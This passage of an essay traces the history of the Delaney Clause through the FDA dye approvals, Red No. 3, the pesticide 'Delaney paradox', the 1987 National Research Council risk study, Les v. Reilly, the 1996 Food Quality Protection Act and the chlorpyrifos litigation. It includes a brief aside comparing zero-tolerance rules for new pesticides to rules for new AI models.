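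On August 7, 1986, the FDA approved two of the dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics such as lipstick, face powder and bath products. Both had caused cancer in laboratory animals, and the agency rejected the industry's attempts to dismiss the tests. A panel of government scientists put the worst-case lifetime risk of cancer at one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19.

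The worst-case figure implies that if all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had used Orange No. 17 at the assumed rate for life, there would have been about a 1-in-80 chance that it caused even one case of cancer. For Red No. 19, the same calculation gives about 27 cases over a 70-year lifetime, or one every two and a half years. The FDA called both risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk." Its general threshold of a one-in-a-million risk over a lifetime was also strict by other safety regulators' standards. Spread over 70 years, it is about 70 times lower than the yearly risk of death that Britain's regulators call broadly acceptable.

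The FDA admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid the approvals, but it relied on an old principle that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The federal appeals court in Washington had said in an earlier air pollution case that agencies could usually make exceptions for trivial matters unless Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid". The FDA argued that Congress had not been so rigid here, and that banning the dyes would not benefit the public.

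Public Citizen sued, and disputed the FDA's legal argument but not its risk estimates. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Judge Williams (1987) wrote for a court that ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". He agreed that the risks were trivial, and wrote that if the law allowed any exception for trivial risks, this looked like a case for it. A person would run a lifetime risk of one in a million by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days, or by spending less than 17 hours a year in Denver, where the altitude increases exposure to cosmic rays. Red No. 19 posed a ninth of that risk.

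He concluded from the wording of the law that it did not. Congress had told the FDA to weigh likely exposure and several other factors when judging other dangers, but had barred it from approving any dye it found to cause cancer in people or animals.

The history of the law supported the same conclusion. In 1960 scientists had asked the House committee to let the government permit minute amounts of a carcinogen when experts judged them probably harmless. The committee had rejected this proposal, which was very close to what the FDA now wanted, because it believed the change would weaken the clause. Flemming had told the committee that if science ever provided a basis for setting safe doses, the department would ask Congress for the power to set them.

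Williams also thought Congress had understandable reasons for a rigid rule. Its members feared cancer, they saw little value in colored lipstick, and they could change the law if it turned out to be a mistake. But he saw no sign that anyone had told them how the clause could make cosmetics more dangerous. Dyes that do not cause cancer only have to be "safe", which permits some risk. A company that cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might legally switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and has twice the risk, one in ten million.

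In March 1987, a few days before its brief was due, the government changed its argument to say that the dyes did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, because the risk at ordinary doses was negligible. The court rejected this as the same claim in another form. Animal tests already used high doses in 1960, so Congress must have expected the FDA to act on high-dose results.

The cosmetics industry warned that this strict reading would spread to food. Researchers had linked even vitamins C and D, calcium and protein to cancer in animals, so a rigid clause might ban parts of a healthy diet. The court replied that it was deciding only the rule on colors. It added that the food law already exempted ingredients experts generally recognized as safe, and that Congress would surely step in if a court banned essential nutrients.

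The industry's trade association asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The government had defended the approvals in the lower court, but the Justice Department opposed further review in its brief in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), and the Court declined to hear the case. In 1992 another appeals court, in *Les v. Reilly*, read the clause for food additives just as strictly in a dispute over pesticide residues.

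### What "safe" meant for benzene

The Supreme Court had taken a much more relaxed view of safety in 1980. The federal agency for workplace safety had cut the legal limit for benzene, which causes leukemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. It had not shown that workers faced a significant risk at the old limit, and the Court struck down the new one. The lead opinion held that "safe" does not mean "risk free" and that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel later quoted this passage.

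Benzene was more dangerous to workers than Orange No. 17 was to people who wore lipstick, yet the law allowed some benzene and none of the dye because the statutes differed. Congress had told the workplace agency to make jobs safe but had not said what level of risk was safe, so the judges gave the word its ordinary meaning. In the Delaney Clause, Congress had declared that a carcinogenic additive is never safe. A legislature that wants zero risk has to say so explicitly, because American judges will not assume that "safe" means zero risk. If it does say so, judges may enforce the rule even when they think the result is foolish.

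### The flavorings and Red No. 3

The clause still has this effect. In 2018, after a petition from environmental and consumer groups, the FDA banned six synthetic flavorings that also occur naturally in plants or common foods: pulegone in peppermint, methyl eugenol in basil, myrcene in thyme, benzophenone in grapes, ethyl acrylate in pineapple and pyridine in coffee. FDLI points out that the ban covered only the synthetic versions, although the natural ones are chemically identical. A candy maker could no longer add synthetic pulegone, for example, but candy could still contain pulegone from a mint plant.

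Besides citing the rat tumors, the petitioners pointed out that labels usually listed the chemicals only as "artificial flavors", so shoppers had no way to avoid them. The complaint is fair, but a labeling rule would address it more directly, and the ban did not cover natural flavorings that contain the same chemicals.

Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye common in candy, frosting and some medicines, took much longer. It was permanently approved for food but only provisionally for cosmetics and drugs applied to the skin. Congress created provisional approvals in 1960 so that companies could keep selling established dyes for two and a half years while they finished testing, and it let the government extend that period. The FDA's *Provisional Listing of Certain Color Additives; Postponement of Closing Dates* (1985) was one such extension, covering nine dyes, including Red No. 3. When the court ruled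 in *Public Citizen v. Young* two years later, those uses of Red No. 3 were still only provisionally approved. The court let the delay stand because the FDA had said it needed more time to review the tests.

In 1990 the FDA ended the provisional approval, citing convincing evidence that the dye caused cancer in male rats, but it left the food approval in place. For the next 35 years, companies could not use Red No. 3 in lipstick but could still put it in candy. Because people eat candy, this distinction makes little sense under the clause or any theory of risk.

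Samuels describes in *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause* how the dye's remaining approval ended. Consumer groups petitioned the FDA in 2022, citing the clause and two studies that had found cancer in male rats. California banned the dye from food in October 2023. On January 15, 2025, the FDA revoked its approval for food and for drugs that people swallow. The agency gave food companies until January 2027 to reformulate their products and drug companies until January 2028.

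The FDA said it revoked approval of Red No. 3 because the law required it to, not because it thought the dye was dangerous. It explained that the dye causes cancer in male rats through a biological process that does not occur in people. Under an ordinary safety standard, that would be a strong reason to keep the approval, but under the Delaney Clause the rats' tumors were enough to require revocation.

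### Keeping the clause or repealing it

Most of the scientific criticism concerns cases like this one. Kolluru's *Experts examine how the FDA defines and regulates cancer-causing food additives* describes a debate among toxicologists and lawyers at a scientific meeting. One example was d-limonene, a citrus flavoring that caused kidney tumors in male rats but not in female rats or mice. Researchers traced the tumors to a protein that male rats produce in large amounts. Suzanne Fitzpatrick, a senior toxicologist at the FDA, said regulators should account for such differences between species and for doses too low to cause cancer.

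Critics also think the clause directs attention to the wrong causes of cancer. The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated that diet accounts for nearly a third of all cancers, and chemical additives, including pesticides, for no more than 1%. John Weisburger, a cancer researcher whose work FDLI cites in support of repeal, argued in 1994 that only a few kinds of additives pose a real risk at the levels in food, mainly those that damage DNA directly. His argument could also support a narrower clause that banned only those additives and let the FDA estimate the risk of the rest.

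At the same meeting, Michael Dourson, a toxicologist at a nonprofit risk-assessment group, argued for keeping the clause because it protects people from chemicals that might harm them. A scientist from one of the groups behind the 2018 petition praised the simplicity of the rule that companies should not put something in food if tests show it causes cancer. A simple rule is easy to enforce, and outsiders can win by pointing to tumors in an animal study. Without the clause, the groups that petitioned against Red No. 3 would have had to show that the FDA was wrong about the risk to people, and they would probably have lost.

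The history of Red No. 3 only partly supports the idea that a zero-tolerance rule makes a slow agency act. The clause was in force for all 35 years that the dye was illegal in lipstick but legal in candy, and the FDA acted only after someone filed a petition. An automatic ban gives officials a reason to hesitate over the finding that triggers it. Merrill thought the agency was probably more willing to find that a new additive caused cancer than that a familiar one did, and some observers believed it was slow to call any additive a carcinogen.

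There is better evidence that a fixed rule resists political pressure. A congressional committee found that FDA staff, and at first the commissioner, had been unwilling to use the de minimis argument to approve Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19. The White House budget office appears to have played a significant part in the decision to approve them. The Justice Department then reportedly pressed the FDA to withdraw its finding that the dyes caused cancer. The court blocked the approvals because the clause gave the FDA no power to ignore trivial risks. An agency with that power would face this kind of pressure over which risks are trivial.

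But the pressure in that case was to approve two dyes whose estimated risks were tiny, so the clause protected the integrity of the process more than anyone's health. The clause also does nothing about untested chemicals. In 1984 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed more than 8,600 substances used in food and found no toxicity information for 46% of them and enough for a complete evaluation of only 5%. A company that never tests its additive may keep selling it, even if a test would have found tumors in rats and forced it off the market. Requiring tests of old additives would probably do more for public health than an absolute ban on the few that fail.

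Repeal therefore has the stronger scientific case, and the argument for keeping the clause rests mainly on distrust of the people who would estimate the risks. The lawmakers of 1960 expected Congress to settle such disputes as knowledge improved. Congress made exceptions for DES and saccharin, but Merrill observed that it would not seriously consider revising the clause as a whole. A vote to allow carcinogens in food is hard to explain to constituents, even when the amounts are harmless. Even Senator Orrin Hatch, who sponsored several bills to restructure food-safety law in the early 1980s, did not mention the clause when he set out the changes he wanted.

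## Pesticide residues and the Delaney paradox

The Delaney Clause exempted most pesticide residues, but if a residue became more concentrated during food processing, the law could treat it as a food additive. A pesticide that caused tumors in rats could therefore be legal on tomatoes but illegal in tomato paste. By the 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had taken over pesticide limits from the FDA in 1970, expected hundreds of such cases.

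### Two standards for one tomato

A company that wanted to sell a pesticide for use on a food crop had to register that use with EPA. The agency would not register the use until it had set a tolerance, the legal maximum residue, for the foods likely to contain the pesticide.

Section 408 of the food law, passed in 1954, covered raw crops. It required regulators to protect public health but also to consider the need for "an adequate, wholesome, and economical food supply". EPA could therefore approve a pesticide that caused cancer in animals if the risk was small or the benefits were large. The National Research Council's 1987 study found that EPA rarely refused a raw-crop limit when the estimated lifetime risk was below one in a million, and rarely granted one when the risk was above 1 in 10,000. Between those levels, it usually looked for ways to reduce exposure and weighed the benefits.

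Section 409, passed in 1958, covered food additives, including some pesticide residues in processed food. A company had to show with reasonable certainty that the residue would do no harm, regardless of the pesticide's benefits. The section also contained the Delaney Clause, which the EPA applied more broadly than the FDA did, counting benign tumors as well as malignant ones.

Under the "flow-through" rule in section 402, a residue in processed food needed no approval under section 409 if the farmer had used the pesticide lawfully, the processor had removed as much of the residue as good manufacturing practice allowed, and the amount left in the ready-to-eat food did not exceed the limit for the raw crop.

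The National Research Council gave the example of benomyl, a fungicide that concentrates in processed tomato products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit for fresh tomatoes is five parts per million and a truckload reaches the cannery with four. The tomatoes are legal, and under the flow-through rule, so is juice that contains four parts per million. To make paste, the cannery boils off most of the water, and the benomyl left behind might reach 20 parts per million. The paste now exceeds the raw-crop limit, so its benomyl is an additive and needs its own limit under section 409. EPA would normally multiply the raw-crop limit by the concentration factor, which here would give 25 parts per million. But benomyl causes tumors in animals, so the Delaney Clause forbids EPA from approving any limit.

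EPA's practice was stricter than the flow-through rule. The agency required approval under section 409 if processing concentrated the residue, even if the result stayed below the raw-crop limit. For example, if tomatoes with one part per million became paste with four, and four was below the limit, the paste would have satisfied the rule as written but still needed approval. If the Delaney Clause prevented that approval, EPA also refused the limit for fresh tomatoes and the registration that depended on it, so a residue in one processed product could keep farmers from using the pesticide on any of the crop.

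Congress does not seem to have planned this. The FDA already had a flow-through regulation for pesticides when Congress began work on food additives. In 1956 the fruit cooperative Sunkist Growers suggested putting a similar rule into the new law. Many members saw pesticides as unavoidable. Thomas Abernethy, a Mississippi congressman on Delaney's committee, wrote that farmers used them "from necessity and not by choice". The National Research Council's legal history found no indication that Congress noticed how the Delaney Clause, added at the last minute, would affect the flow-through rule.

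### How strict rules for new pesticides protected old ones

The Delaney paradox is that a zero-tolerance rule applied to new substances keeps older, riskier ones in use. It arose with pesticides because EPA tested new products much more thoroughly than it had tested old ones. The same problem could occur with AI if a zero-tolerance rule applied only to new models and left older ones in service.

From the late 1970s, companies with a new pesticide generally had to supply tumor studies and data on how processing affected residues. If the studies found tumors and processing concentrated the residues, EPA refused the application. Older pesticides had reached the market with far less testing. Of the 115 that EPA reviewed, only 23% had all the tumor data it now required, and 36% had no adequate tumor data. Missing data protected these products from the clause, as it did untested food additives.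 By 1987, according to the National Research Council, EPA had never used the clause to revoke an existing limit.

EPA first allowed the fungicide fosetyl-Al on food in 1983, but it refused the maker's request to sell it for use on hops. The estimated lifetime cancer risk was one in 100 million, and EPA rarely refused a pesticide on a raw crop even when the risk was one in a million. It refused fosetyl-Al because the fungicide had caused tumors in animals and its use on hops needed a section 409 limit.

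Older fungicides with much higher estimated risks stayed in use. The study put the lifetime risk from zineb, which had been legal on food since 1955, at about 7 in 10,000. That is roughly 70,000 times the figure for fosetyl-Al on hops, mostly because zineb's figure covers 83 food uses and people eat far more fruit and vegetables than hops. By the study's figures, zineb is about four times as potent per milligram. If both left the same amount of residue on a crop, switching to fosetyl-Al would cut the estimated risk by about three-quarters, but EPA could not take even that reduction into account.

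Two other refusals depended on whether the crop was processed. EPA rejected the insecticide amitraz for apples but allowed it on pears, because its guidelines recognized no processed form of pears. It rejected permethrin for tomatoes in general but permitted it on Florida tomatoes grown only to be sold fresh. Permethrin's estimated risk on tomatoes was 1 in 10,000, so the clause blocked a more than trivial risk in that case.

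The National Research Council also described how refusing to approve a pesticide could increase cancer risk. Suppose two pesticides work equally well on apples. One is a stronger carcinogen but does not concentrate in apple products, while the other is weaker but concentrates slightly. The clause forces EPA to ban the weaker one, so growers buy more of the stronger one. The clause can also help keep old pesticides in use. When EPA considers canceling one, it weighs the benefits of keeping it, and those look larger if the clause has kept safer substitutes off the market.

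### The 1987 study

EPA asked for the study in February 1985 because it was about to review older pesticides and expected many of them to conflict with the clause. The committee started from EPA's list of 53 pesticides known or suspected to cause tumors, out of 289 used on food. It had enough data to estimate the risk from 28 of them.

For each pesticide, the committee multiplied three quantities:

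lifetime risk = food eaten × residue in the food × potency

The committee took the amounts of food people ate from a 1977–78 government survey and used the legal limits as the residue levels. EPA supplied the potency figures. It fitted a line to the tumor rates in animals on high doses and extended the line down to the doses people eat. EPA used the upper end of the statistical range, so the true potency was probably lower. In the study's units, exposure to zineb was 0.0408 and its potency was 0.0176, and multiplying them gives an estimated cancer risk of about 7 in 10,000.

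Ten pesticides on 15 foods accounted for almost 80% of the total estimated risk. Fungicides accounted for about 60%, although they made up less than 10% by weight of the pesticides farmers applied. About 90% of the risk came from uses regulators had approved before 1978.

The committee then compared four policies. Two banned residues of any pesticide that caused tumors, and two banned only those with an estimated risk above one in a million for a given crop.

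| Policy | Where it looks for risk | Estimated risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | All food | 100% |
| Zero risk | Processed food | 55% |
| One in a million | Raw and processed food together | 98% |
| One in a million | Processed food only | 35% |

When either processed-food policy banned a residue, it also banned the pesticide on the raw crop. About 45% of the risk still fell outside these policies because it came from foods that EPA considered to have no processed form, including meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables.

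The policy that removed 98% of the estimated risk would have revoked only 32% of the tolerances, or legal limits, for the 28 pesticides. A zero-risk policy for all food would also have revoked the rest, which accounted for only 2% of the risk. The committee expected this to cause severe problems for some crops, because about 90% of fungicides by weight were suspected of causing tumors and growers had few replacements.

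A National Research Council committee recommended a single negligible-risk standard for raw and processed food and for old and new pesticides. According to the council, the committee would not have endorsed a standard that covered only some foods or some pesticides. It also wanted EPA to start with the pesticides and crops that posed the most risk, and to review all the suspect pesticides on a crop together. Nine fungicides that could generally replace one another made up about 90% of fungicide sales, so banning one might increase sales of a worse one.

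### How reliable the estimates were

The committee assumed that farmers treated every acre with every permitted pesticide, that every food contained the maximum legal residue, and that people ate this diet for 70 years. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Dennis Heldman of the National Food Processors Association told senators the study overstated the risks by 100 to 1,000 times. He also said that 99% of food samples had no detectable pesticides. That is hard to reconcile with government checks cited in the study, which found illegal residues in 3% to 4% of samples, unless he was describing a different set of foods.

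Missing data could also make the estimates too low. The committee had no potency figures for many of the suspect pesticides, so these added nothing to the total. It also left out drinking water and possible interactions between chemicals. It lacked good measurements of how processing concentrated residues, so it assumed that a processed food with no limit of its own carried the same residue as the raw crop. It tested this assumption on fungicides in tomatoes. If the raw tomatoes carried the maximum legal residue and processing concentrated it tenfold, the estimated risk rose by 331%. If they carried a tenth of the maximum, the estimate fell by 51% with the same processing.

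One herbicide, linuron, accounted for about a quarter of the total. EPA classed it only as a "possible" human carcinogen, and the committee thought a fuller review of the evidence would probably change its estimate. Pesticide companies also had links to the study. The National Research Council listed one committee member from FMC, one from du Pont and one who had retired from Monsanto. Several manufacturers helped pay for publication, although the high risk estimates did not obviously benefit them.

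The committee told readers to rely on general patterns and not on individual numbers. Its finding that old pesticides accounted for most of the risk is more secure than its estimate that a negligible-risk policy would remove 98% of the risk. Even large errors would be unlikely to reverse the old pesticides' 90% share. But if all the risk estimates were 100 times too high, many uses would fall below one in a million and stay legal, so the policy would remove a smaller share of the risk. The committee expected smaller reductions in practice, partly because EPA would still consider benefits, but it believed the policy would outperform a zero rule limited to processed food.

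### EPA's new policy and Les v. Reilly

In October 1988, EPA adopted part of the committee's advice and announced that it would allow a carcinogenic pesticide to concentrate in processed food if the risk was de minimis, which in practice generally meant a lifetime risk of one in a million or less. According to *The Delaney Clause*, an article in the Department of Agriculture magazine FoodReview, the change would apply to new pesticides and to new and old uses of established ones. A year earlier, in *Public Citizen v. Young*, a federal appeals court had rejected the FDA's similar argument about dyes but left open whether the same answer applied to food additives.

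On the same day, EPA listed pesticides that it had found to cause cancer. They included benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, which it had approved in various processed foods before it had evidence that they caused cancer. It decided not to revoke those approvals immediately because it considered the risks de minimis. This policy, which was meant to resolve the Delaney paradox, first came before a court because it kept older pesticides in use.

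Opponents petitioned EPA in 1989 to revoke the approvals, and went to court when it refused. They won in the Ninth Circuit in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Judge Schroeder held that once EPA had found that an additive caused cancer, the clause left it no discretion. EPA argued that Congress had never meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly through the additives law, but she replied that a pesticide had been the main reason for the clause. The FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food, and Delaney had told Congress that the door this opened "should be slammed shut and locked".

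EPA also cited the 1987 study to argue that strict enforcement could ban some pesticides while leaving more dangerous ones in use. The Ninth Circuit did not dispute this, but said the agency was asking for a "more enlightened system" than Congress had created, and that only Congress could provide it. This was a sound reading of the law, especially since bills to create a negligible-risk standard were already before both houses.

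The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides were now at risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had led EPA during the case, warned that more harmful pesticides might replace low-risk ones.

It was less clear how much farmers would lose. The California Farm Bureau told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that California growers made little use of the four pesticides on food for processing and could probably find alternatives, though they worried about which pesticides would be next. *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, published by the environmental advocacy group EWG, found that the clause prohibited only about 80 of 7,000 pesticide tolerances. The larger threat was EPA's policy of refusing to allow a pesticide on a raw crop when it could not approve the residue in processed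 food. In 1993, EPA sought public comment on a petition that called this policy illegal and unsound. GAO reported that after the ruling EPA had proposed revoking the processed-food limits named in the case, but had not yet revoked the matching raw-crop limits. Congress ended the dispute in 1996 by exempting pesticide residues from the clause.

### Whether zero was to blame

Defenders of the clause can reply that the problem was the special treatment of old pesticides, and the 1987 study gives them a good deal of support. It found that most of the risk came from old pesticides, and that neither the food law nor the pesticide registration law gave a clear basis for treating them differently from new ones. Its comparison of policies also helps the defenders, because a zero rule removed more of the estimated risk than a negligible-risk rule when both covered the same food. The zero rule removed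 100% against 98% for all food, and 55% against 35% for processed food. The committee's preferred policy, negligible risk for all food, removed more than the zero rule for processed food (98% against 55%) because it covered far more food.

EPA's procedures were also at fault. A study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, linked EPA's poor record on risky pesticides to "glaringly ineffective administrative procedures". ACUS (1993) warned that without better procedures, a new legal standard would fail as the old one had.

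But the zero standard helps explain why the old pesticides kept their special treatment. If EPA found that an old fungicide caused tumors and concentrated in processed food, the clause required it to ban the residue, and its own policy then required it to ban the fungicide on the entire crop. The clause did not let EPA set a lower limit instead or give growers time to find a replacement. That gave EPA, like the FDA, a reason to hesitate to make that finding, and it usually cited missing data when it left an old limit in place. The committee also complained that the clause kept EPA's staff in long disputes about whether a pesticide caused tumors at all, when they could have been working on the largest risks.

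Even if EPA had treated old and new pesticides equally by revoking every dangerous old limit, the clause's zero standard would still have kept fosetyl-Al off hops. The fungicide's estimated risk was one in 100 million.

Fosetyl-Al would have met a one-in-a-million limit, but such a limit could produce the same paradox at a higher level of risk. Suppose a new fungicide has a risk of five in a million and would replace one with a risk of five in 10,000. A strict limit would keep the new product off the market, even though switching to it would reduce the risk a hundredfold. To avoid this, a regulator has to compare a new product with the one it would replace. The Delaney Clause ruled out that comparison, and the committee saw the power to approve slightly risky pesticides that displaced worse ones as an important advantage of a more flexible standard.

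## The 1996 replacement of zero tolerance for pesticides

The Delaney Clause applied to hops because growers dry them, which concentrates any pesticide residue, and EPA counted dried hops as a processed food. Brewers objected that nobody eats dried hops and that very little of the pesticide ends up in beer. According to Holt's *Modernize our Food Safety Laws*, written for a group that wanted the clause repealed, Congress told EPA to reclassify dried hops as a raw crop, which exempted them from the clause. Congress then used a similar method for all pesticides in 1996.

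### How a definition removed pesticides from the clause

The Delaney Clause bans carcinogenic "food additives". In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the U.S. Congress changed the definition of that term and left the clause's wording unchanged. The old definition excluded pesticide residues on raw crops but could include residues in processed food. The new definition excludes both, and a rewritten section 408 now covers them.

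The clause still governs additives other than pesticide residues, and *Pesticide Legislation*, a 1998 Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, corrected the many newspapers that had reported that Congress repealed it. But EPA can now set a tolerance for a carcinogenic fungicide in tomato paste, even though the fungicide becomes more concentrated there, if the residue meets the new safety standard.

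The Act also kept more sensitive tests from making the standard stricter. Representative Dave Camp said during the debate (Congressional Record, 1996) that instruments had improved from detecting parts per million in the 1950s to parts per trillion, enough to find a glass of beer in Lake Michigan. Under the Act, each pesticide tolerance is a fixed number. EPA may set one only if there is a practical method for measuring the residue, and may not set it below that method's detection limit.

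### Why nobody voted against it

Earlier attempts to change the clause had failed. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the clause's defenders only had to suggest that politicians who supported repeal favored more cancer. After *Les v. Reilly*, leaving the law alone would hurt the food industry. In a settlement that followed the ruling, EPA agreed to start phasing out some fungicides in 1996. Food processors who relied on them asked Congress for help and expected to give something up in return. Growers of fresh produce also had reason to worry, because in January 1996 EPA reaffirmed its policy of revoking the raw-crop limit along with the processed-food limit.

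Holt wrote that the Delaney Clause might require EPA to revoke as many as 140 tolerances for 77 pesticides. *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, published in *Resources* by a Washington research institute two months after the Act, predicted that without the Act strawberries would have become rare, seasonal and very expensive. That forecast is hard to check because the Act took effect first, but the fear behind it was enough to get the industry to negotiate.

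Republicans also needed an environmental success. In *Happy 30-Year Anniversary FQPA!*, Aidala (2026) recalls press reports that lobbyists were shaping the new Republican Congress's environmental bills. By the summer of 1996, the Speaker's office was reportedly looking for a "green vote". Congressional staff who had met the main interest groups in earlier food safety talks already knew the issues.

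The Los Angeles Times' *Reform of Pesticide Rules Passes House Unanimously* (1996) reports that the two sides met privately that July. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who had worked on pesticide law for decades, and Thomas Bliley, the Virginia Republican who chaired the House Commerce Committee, each accepted positions they had rejected before.

The industry got rid of zero tolerance for pesticides and gained a single standard for raw and processed food. Once EPA had found a residue safe under the new standard, states needed EPA's permission to set stricter limits. Companies also received up to three more years of exclusive rights to their safety data if they registered pesticides for small crops, where sales often do not cover the cost of testing.

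But the industry did not get the bill it had originally supported. That version would have allowed any "negligible" risk, and larger risks where the pesticide's benefits justified them. EWG's *Pay to Spray* (1996) had criticized it for giving farmers' profits the same weight as public health. The final Act set a health standard with only a narrow exception for benefits. Health and environmental groups also won extra protection for children, a review of every existing pesticide tolerance and a program to test whether pesticides interfere with hormones. California kept its right to require warnings on food.

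The House passed the bill on July 23 by 417 votes to 0, with 16 members not voting. The Senate approved it the next day by unanimous consent, and President Clinton signed it on August 3. Mary Raftery of the California Public Interest Research Group told the Los Angeles Times that the Act traded a ban on carcinogens for risk assessments that had never proved accurate.

### What "reasonable certainty of no harm" requires

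The new standard dated from about the same time as the Delaney Clause. In 1958 a House committee wrote that a "safe" additive was one with a reasonable certainty of no harm, and that the law could not require proof "beyond any possible doubt". EPA already applied this test to residues of non-carcinogenic pesticides in processed food. The 1996 Act extended it to carcinogens and raw crops.

EPA must be reasonably certain that no harm will result from a person's total exposure to a pesticide. It has to add up exposure from all foods, drinking water, and home and garden products. EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* notes that exposure at work does not count, so the total leaves out what a farmworker absorbs in the field. EPA must also consider other pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

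The Act does not specify how much exposure is safe. For harms that occur only above a certain dose, known as threshold effects, the House Commerce Committee expected EPA to find the highest dose at which animals showed no effect and divide it by 100. The Act requires a further tenfold margin for infants and children, because they may be more sensitive than adults and the data on them may be incomplete. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children.

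Together these rules set a daily exposure limit for each pesticide. Suppose, for illustration, that an insecticide shows no effect in animals at 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, and the tenfold margin for children lowers this to 0.005 milligrams, or 5 micrograms. A 10-kilogram toddler could therefore take in up to 50 micrograms a day.

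| Toddler's daily exposure, in micrograms | All uses allowed | Home use ended | Second insecticide counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Drinking water | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flea treatment at home | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Similar insecticide in food | not counted | not counted | 30 |
| Total, against a limit of 50 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

Every source in the first column is below 50 micrograms, but together they exceed the budget. EPA could solve this by ending the flea treatment, which would leave room for 20 micrograms from new crops. If the toddler also ate 15 micrograms of another insecticide that acts on the body in the same way and is twice as potent, EPA would count it as 30 micrograms of the first. That would bring the total back to 60, so EPA would have to restrict one of the two on some crops. Without the children's margin, the budget would be 500 micrograms, and everything in the table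 would fit.

Many carcinogens have no known threshold, so EPA cannot set their limits by dividing a harmless dose by 100. For these, the committee expected the agency to allow a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million, the figure EPA already used. This number is in the committee's report but not in the Act.

The exception for benefits applies only to these non-threshold effects, and only to existing pesticide tolerances. EPA may keep a tolerance that fails the safety standard if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk or if losing the pesticide would significantly disrupt the domestic food supply. The risk in any year also may not exceed ten times the safe yearly level, and lifetime risk may not exceed twice the safe lifetime level. If the safe lifetime risk is one in a million over 70 years, a person exposed at ten times the safe yearly level would reach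 the doubled lifetime limit in 14 years. The tolerance must also be safe for infants and children, and EPA must review the exception after five years.

Resources doubted that companies would often use the exception, because it would at most double the residue they could leave on food, while a company that showed its pesticide had a threshold might win approval for up to forty times as much. The magazine expected the Act to bring laboratories more business, since companies would pay for studies of how their products caused tumors. Such studies had been nearly useless to companies under the Delaney Clause.

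### What the review changed

Companies that sold old pesticides had little reason to supply missing data quickly, so the Act set deadlines. EPA had to review a third of all existing pesticide tolerances within three years, two-thirds within six and all within ten.

By 2006, EPA had reviewed about 99% of more than 9,700 pesticide tolerances, the legal limits on residues in food. It recommended revoking 3,200, changing 1,200 and keeping 5,237. The Delaney Clause had threatened at most 140 tolerances, so the 1996 Act removed far more than strict enforcement of the clause would have. The 3,200 revocations probably overstate the change in what people ate. Before the Act, EPA took an average of six years to revoke a tolerance after canceling the pesticide's use on food, so some of the revoked tolerances must have been for uses that had already ended.

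The best-known restrictions were on organophosphates, a family of insecticides that disrupt nerve signals in insects and people. In 1999 EPA ended many uses of methyl parathion and restricted azinphos-methyl, citing the risks to children. In 2000 it ended most household uses of another organophosphate, chlorpyrifos. The Delaney Clause would not have addressed these risks, because it dealt only with cancer. *Resources* had predicted in 1996 that EPA might come to accept some pesticides that caused tumors in animals while restricting others that did not cause tumors but might harm the very young.

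Farm groups said losing organophosphates would cost agriculture $1.8 billion a year, and some farmers accused EPA of enforcing "zero risk" under another name, which EPA denied. Environmental groups complained that the agency too readily accepted companies' data as grounds for a smaller children's safety margin. The science behind that margin was disputed from the start. A 1993 National Research Council study had found that children could differ from adults in their exposure and sensitivity to pesticides. *Resources* called the basis for a general tenfold margin weak and cited evidence that few substances were sufficiently more dangerous to infants to justify it.

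The safety margins also had the unwelcome effect of giving companies a reason to test pesticides on people. Part of the hundredfold margin allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than laboratory animals, and a company could reduce that part with data from human subjects. Interest in such experiments revived after the Act. EPA imposed a moratorium on them in 1998 for ethical and scientific reasons, but later allowed them under strict rules that exclude children and pregnant women.

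### The dispute over chlorpyrifos

After 2000, farmers could still use chlorpyrifos on many crops. In 2007 two environmental groups, Pesticide Action Network North America and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned EPA to revoke all tolerances for the insecticide. The Peanut Grower, a farming magazine, reports that the groups considered the permitted residues unsafe. Research had linked chlorpyrifos with harm to the developing nervous system during pregnancy and childhood.

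EPA proposed to revoke the tolerances for chlorpyrifos in 2015, then denied the petition to revoke them in 2017 after a change of administration. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit ordered EPA to issue a final rule within 60 days, which EPA said ruled out public comment and "further fact-finding". EPA revoked all the tolerances that August, 14 years after the petition was filed.

Sugar beet growers and other farm groups challenged the rule in a different court, the Eighth Circuit. EPA's scientists had earlier identified 11 crops on which chlorpyrifos might be safe if farmers stopped using it on the others, the same reasoning as in the exposure budget. In 2023 the court held that EPA had not properly considered keeping those uses and vacated the rule as "arbitrary and capricious", which restored the old tolerances.

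In December 2024 EPA proposed to revoke the chlorpyrifos tolerances again for everything except 11 crops, including apples, soybeans and wheat. According to Agriculture Dive, a trade publication, those crops accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos used on farms between 2014 and 2018. EPA still thought total use could fall by 70% from its historical level, because farmers would also face restrictions that varied by location. Manufacturers had already agreed to stop making chlorpyrifos for other crops, so the publication called the proposal somewhat symbolic.

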